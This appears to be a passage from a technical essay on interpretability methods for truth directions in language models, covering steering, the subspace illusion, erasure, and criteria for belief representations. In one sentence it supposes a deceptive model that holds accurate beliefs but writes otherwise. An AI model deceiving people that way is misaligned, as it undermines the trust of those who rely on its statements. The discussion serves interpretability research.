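Steering can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes steering as "a causality test for probes", and success does show that moving the activations along the direction causes the output to change. But the unaltered model may make its judgments in another way. Even when a direction passes both a classification test and a steering test in the same domain, we may still not know how the model separates true from false there.

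### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a narrow form of activation patching. It copies only the activation's position along one direction d, of length 1, from a source run:

x_patched = x + (d·x_source − d·x) d

To change the output, d needs two properties. Its score must differ between the two runs, or the patch copies nothing, and movement along it must affect later computation. A misleading direction gets these properties from different parts:

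1. Take a disconnected direction, along which activations vary with the concept but which has no effect on the output.
2. Take a dormant direction, which could change the output but along which the two runs don't differ.
3. Add the two together and scale the sum to length 1.
4. Patch along the sum. The disconnected part determines the size of the push, and the dormant part carries it to the output.

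Patching along either part alone would do nothing.

Their toy network turns an input x into three entries, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, changes the entries from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third entry would also give an output of 5.

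Steering can go wrong in the same way. If an input of 1 stands for a true statement and −1 for a false one, the misleading direction classifies them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Marks and Tegmark's dose rule adds exactly (1, 1, 0), which raises the output by 2. That is the full normal gap between the outputs for false and true statements, so the NIE is also 1, although the network normally carries the input to the output only through the third entry.

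A difference in means can't contain a part that is dormant in its own domain, because true and false statements don't differ along a dormant part, but it can contain a part that is dormant in a new domain. In the invented example with one shared entry and one A-only entry, the difference in means from domain A classified statements in domain B through the shared entry and changed the verdict through the A-only entry, which is dormant in B. Such a direction has causal generality because adding it shifts judgments in B as intended, but this success doesn't show how the model judges statements in B.

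### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and stop just before the recipient's name. If the sentence has Mary and John visit a shop and John then hand over some milk, the model predicts "Mary" next. To do this, it keeps track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train one direction inside layer 8's feed-forward network and another in the residual stream after that layer. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much of the model's log-odds in favour of the right name each patch removed.

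| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't reach the output. Patching the whole feed-forward activation slightly helped the model. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the network's weights with random ones. This is strong evidence that such directions don't have to reflect anything the model has learned.

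Patching the residual stream is safer because every update at a token position passes through it, so no earlier computation at that position can bypass the patch. Most truth directions come from the residual stream. However, a model that outputs its truth judgment later in the prompt can also use information from other positions, and part of the direction can still be dormant in a new domain.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

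Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They apply the check in the table's last row to the toy network's third entry, the direction (0, 0, 1). This direction also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since moving along that part leaves the output unchanged. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. By this check, the direction is an illusion too, although Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

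That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, but the remaining vector has a length of 0.45. When rescaled to length 1, it moves the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect under this version of the check, so the toy network can't show whether the check works. Because the network outputs a single number, only one direction remains once the disconnected part is removed. GPT-2's feed-forward network has 768 outputs, and the check did separate the two learned directions there.

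Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. Patching along the feed-forward direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of 46.7 per cent is large for one component, because several components often share a task. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only encode "return this answer".

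The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward network could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely. They also concede that rotating the toy network's axes swaps the genuine and misleading directions, so in their argument they treat components such as attention heads and feed-forward networks as natural units. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the model's hidden causal structure.

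Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a measurement that both sides could use. They patch the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training, and compare its effect with that of the learned direction. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

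In Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS trained a direction to reverse the model's judgment of a film. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole activation produced 10 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input. Patching only the learned direction produced 86 per cent, and freezing the model's attention patterns removed 89 per cent of the direction's effect. Across the experiments, most cases in which a direction had a larger effect than the whole activation disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of whole-activation patching rather than to produce the largest possible effect.

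A direction can be genuine even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. This happened with Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction (140.7 per cent against 123.6), which several other checks supported. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not steering, but their comparison raises a question about Marks and Tegmark's results. For Spanish translations, Marks and Tegmark's patching showed no build-up of information over the full stop, yet steering there shifted the model's verdict. If patching the whole activation there has no effect, the steering result isn't evidence that the model normally uses that position. But Marks and Tegmark patched one activation at a time and steered a whole group, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Patching the whole group from a true translation into a false one would allow a fair comparison.

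### Pushing activations outside their normal range

A steering vector can also create activations that no ordinary text produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this for three methods: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and a variant of DAS. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

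Adding the difference in means can push activations outside their normal range even at the standard dose. In an example from Grant and colleagues, class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two, and passes on the result only if it is positive, so it outputs zero for all four natural activations. Adding the difference in means to the first member of B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates this unit, and the unit alone switches the decision to A. The second member of B also switches, but through a unit that natural members of A activate. The success rate is 100 per cent, but it does not show that the two members switch through different mechanisms.

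Pushing an activation outside its normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the change. It can also do harm that a single test misses, because the same altered activation may give the intended answer in one context and an unrelated answer in another. In small synthetic networks, Grant and colleagues found that interventions transferred less well to new classes when they produced activations further from natural ones, and this distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in performance. This is only a correlation, but it gives researchers who test transfer between domains a reason to report the distance.

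Natural activations may also follow a curve, in which case steering in a straight line moves activations off that curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's number predictions from a centre of 300 to a centre of 500. Steering in a straight line produced the right centre but spread the predictions too widely, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to normal. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) develops a similar method for keeping steered activations on the surface where natural activations lie.

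These results matter most for large pushes along truth directions, such as those in Kazei's experiment, where pushing either way changed the answers about equally. They also matter for Marks and Tegmark's intervention, because adding a moderate vector at seven layers can produce a large total shift.

### Adding a direction and erasing it

Adding a direction tests whether the change is sufficient to alter the output, while erasing the direction tests whether the model needs it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed an erasure test for BERT, a language model that fills in words from the context on both sides. As in Stratified INLP, they removed one probe direction after another for a grammatical property, until no linear probe could predict the property better than always guessing the most common label. They then compared how well BERT predicted words after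 this removal with how well it did after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
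| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Before erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy because its input included those words. A probe could detect phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did not lower word accuracy. Erasing parts of speech lowered it much more than random erasure did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the loss in word accuracy. The last row is less informative because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and erasing any 738 of them removes nearly all the information.

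Whether a model needs a property also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random erasure lowered it to 57.3. Similarly, a model could need a truth direction to judge a statement but not to copy it.

LEACE, the later erasure method that the truthfulness spectrum study used, does less collateral damage. For a property with two values, such as true and false, it needs to remove only one dimension:

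x_erased = x − [ w·(x − μ) / (w·d) ] d, with w = Σ_x⁻¹ d

d is the difference in means, μ is the overall average and Σ_x is the covariance of all the activations. The method measures truth along the classifier w but subtracts it along d. After the subtraction, the average true and false activations are equal, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Later layers may still extract truth nonlinearly or from other token positions, so even this erasure can miss information that the model uses.

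### Why erasing one direction can look harmless

A model may carry the same information along several directions. Suppose three truth directions each add 2 to the log-odds of TRUE over FALSE for a true statement. The total is 6, which gives TRUE a probability of 0.998. Erasing one direction lowers the log-odds to 4 and the probability to 0.982, so the model still answers TRUE. Erasing all three lowers the probability to 0.5. A study that erased one direction at a time and counted changed answers would find each direction unnecessary, even though the model depends on the three together.

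Backup components can hide the loss more completely. Makelov and colleagues note that some components are normally inactive on a task but take over after an intervention. If erasing a direction has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. This is a particular concern for truth, because the truthfulness spectrum study found at least five perpendicular directions in a 70B model that classified truth well across domains. The study did not test how erasing them one after another would affect the model's answers. However, Yu and colleagues changed nearly all of their models' correct answers by removing one direction within a topic, so redundancy doesn't always protect a model.

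Erasure can also harm performance by removing something that merely correlates with truth. Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by explicitly giving BERT the erased property back and retraining the later layers. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for every property except grammatical relations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining tests to check that patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

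### When does a direction represent truth?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), a philosophy paper, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. A high AUROC is evidence only for the first condition.

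Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt this approach to belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across domains.
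- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

If a direction classifies truth across domains, that is evidence of uniformity. A direction that reverses sign between subjects fails this criterion, because decoding it would require a different rule for each subject. If steering along a direction changes the model's truth judgments across domains, that is evidence of use in each domain tested, though the subspace illusion shows that this evidence isn't conclusive. A model could satisfy use without uniformity by using a different truth direction in every domain. It could also have a single direction that classifies truth in every domain but has no effect on its output, which would satisfy only uniformity.

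Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of a model using a direction include more than true-or-false verdicts. If a researcher pushes the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model might recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one "because it is cheaper". This would be better evidence of use than a switch from TRUE to FALSE, since the model would be drawing a practical conclusion from the altered claim. However, the right conclusion depends on the model's aims, since a deceptive model also needs accurate beliefs but writes different things based on them than an honest model does.

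Harding's criterion of use is relative to a task, so a direction could represent truth when a model judges statements but not when it writes them. This fits Bajwa and Poesio's results, which show a gap between judging and writing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account of representation shouldn't depend on the task. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein consider that criterion redundant for truth, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value.

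We could also call something a truth direction just because it encodes truth, whether or not the model uses it. That is enough for monitoring a model, just as tree rings are enough to tell a tree's age although the tree doesn't use them. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes several levels of representation, one of which requires only that information be in a usable format, such as one a linear probe can read. But it also argues that information plays no role in explaining behaviour if other parts of the system can't access it.

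The encoding view is reasonable as a choice of terminology, and the definition of a truth direction follows it, since it doesn't mention use. But too many vectors qualify. Two probes can rank statements almost identically while pointing in nearly perpendicular directions, so encoding alone can't identify one of them as the model's representation of truth. A correlation with steering can't do so either. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that how well two classes separate strongly predicts how well steering works, but it leaves open whether the model uses the separation.

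### An adequate test

A study of causal generality should fill both tables, AUROC and intervention effect, for the same directions and domains. With eight domains, each table has 56 cells in which the training and test domains differ. The study should also fit a direction on seven domains at a time and test it on the eighth, using both difference-in-means and logistic regression. It needs several further comparisons:

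| Part of the test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Several strengths in both signs | Whether the effect grows with the dose and reverses with the sign, as damage to the model would not |
| At least 100 random directions of equal length | How large an effect arbitrary pushes of that size produce |
| A probability-matched control | Whether the effect comes from how expected the text is |
| Negated statements in every domain | Whether the push follows the truth of the whole sentence |
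| Whole-activation patching at the same places | Whether the model normally carries the information there |
| Erasing truth directions one after another | Whether the model needs them, individually or together |
| Verdicts and written answers | Whether the effect extends beyond choosing between two words |

The steering strengths should range from a quarter to about twice the normal gap between true and false statements, and the study should report how far steering at each strength moves activations from natural ones. For the probability control, researchers could fit truth directions on true and false statements to which the model assigns equal probability, and compare them with Marks and Tegmark's probable-text direction at the same length. Half the verdict prompts should swap the answer labels, so that any bias toward the word TRUE cancels out.

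For each cell, the study should report the shift in log-odds and the share of changed verdicts as well as the NIE, because the NIE can look large when the normal gap is small. With 1,000 statements per cell, the difference between two shares has a standard error of at most about 2.2 percentage points if the two samples are independent, so a five-point effect would be detectable. For written answers, the study should ask both factual questions and practical ones, such as which record player to choose, and score correctness and coherence separately.

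A direction would have causal generality if steering with it moved the model's verdicts the intended way in domains outside its training data, and by more than nearly all the random directions did. Reversing the direction's sign would also have to reverse the effect, and the effect would have to hold for negated statements. To show that the model also uses the direction, whole-activation patching would have to work at the same places, and erasing the direction, alone or together with its substitutes, would have to weaken the model's judgments. The correlation between the two tables across the 56 cells would show how well a direction's success at classifying in a new domain predicts its success at steering there.
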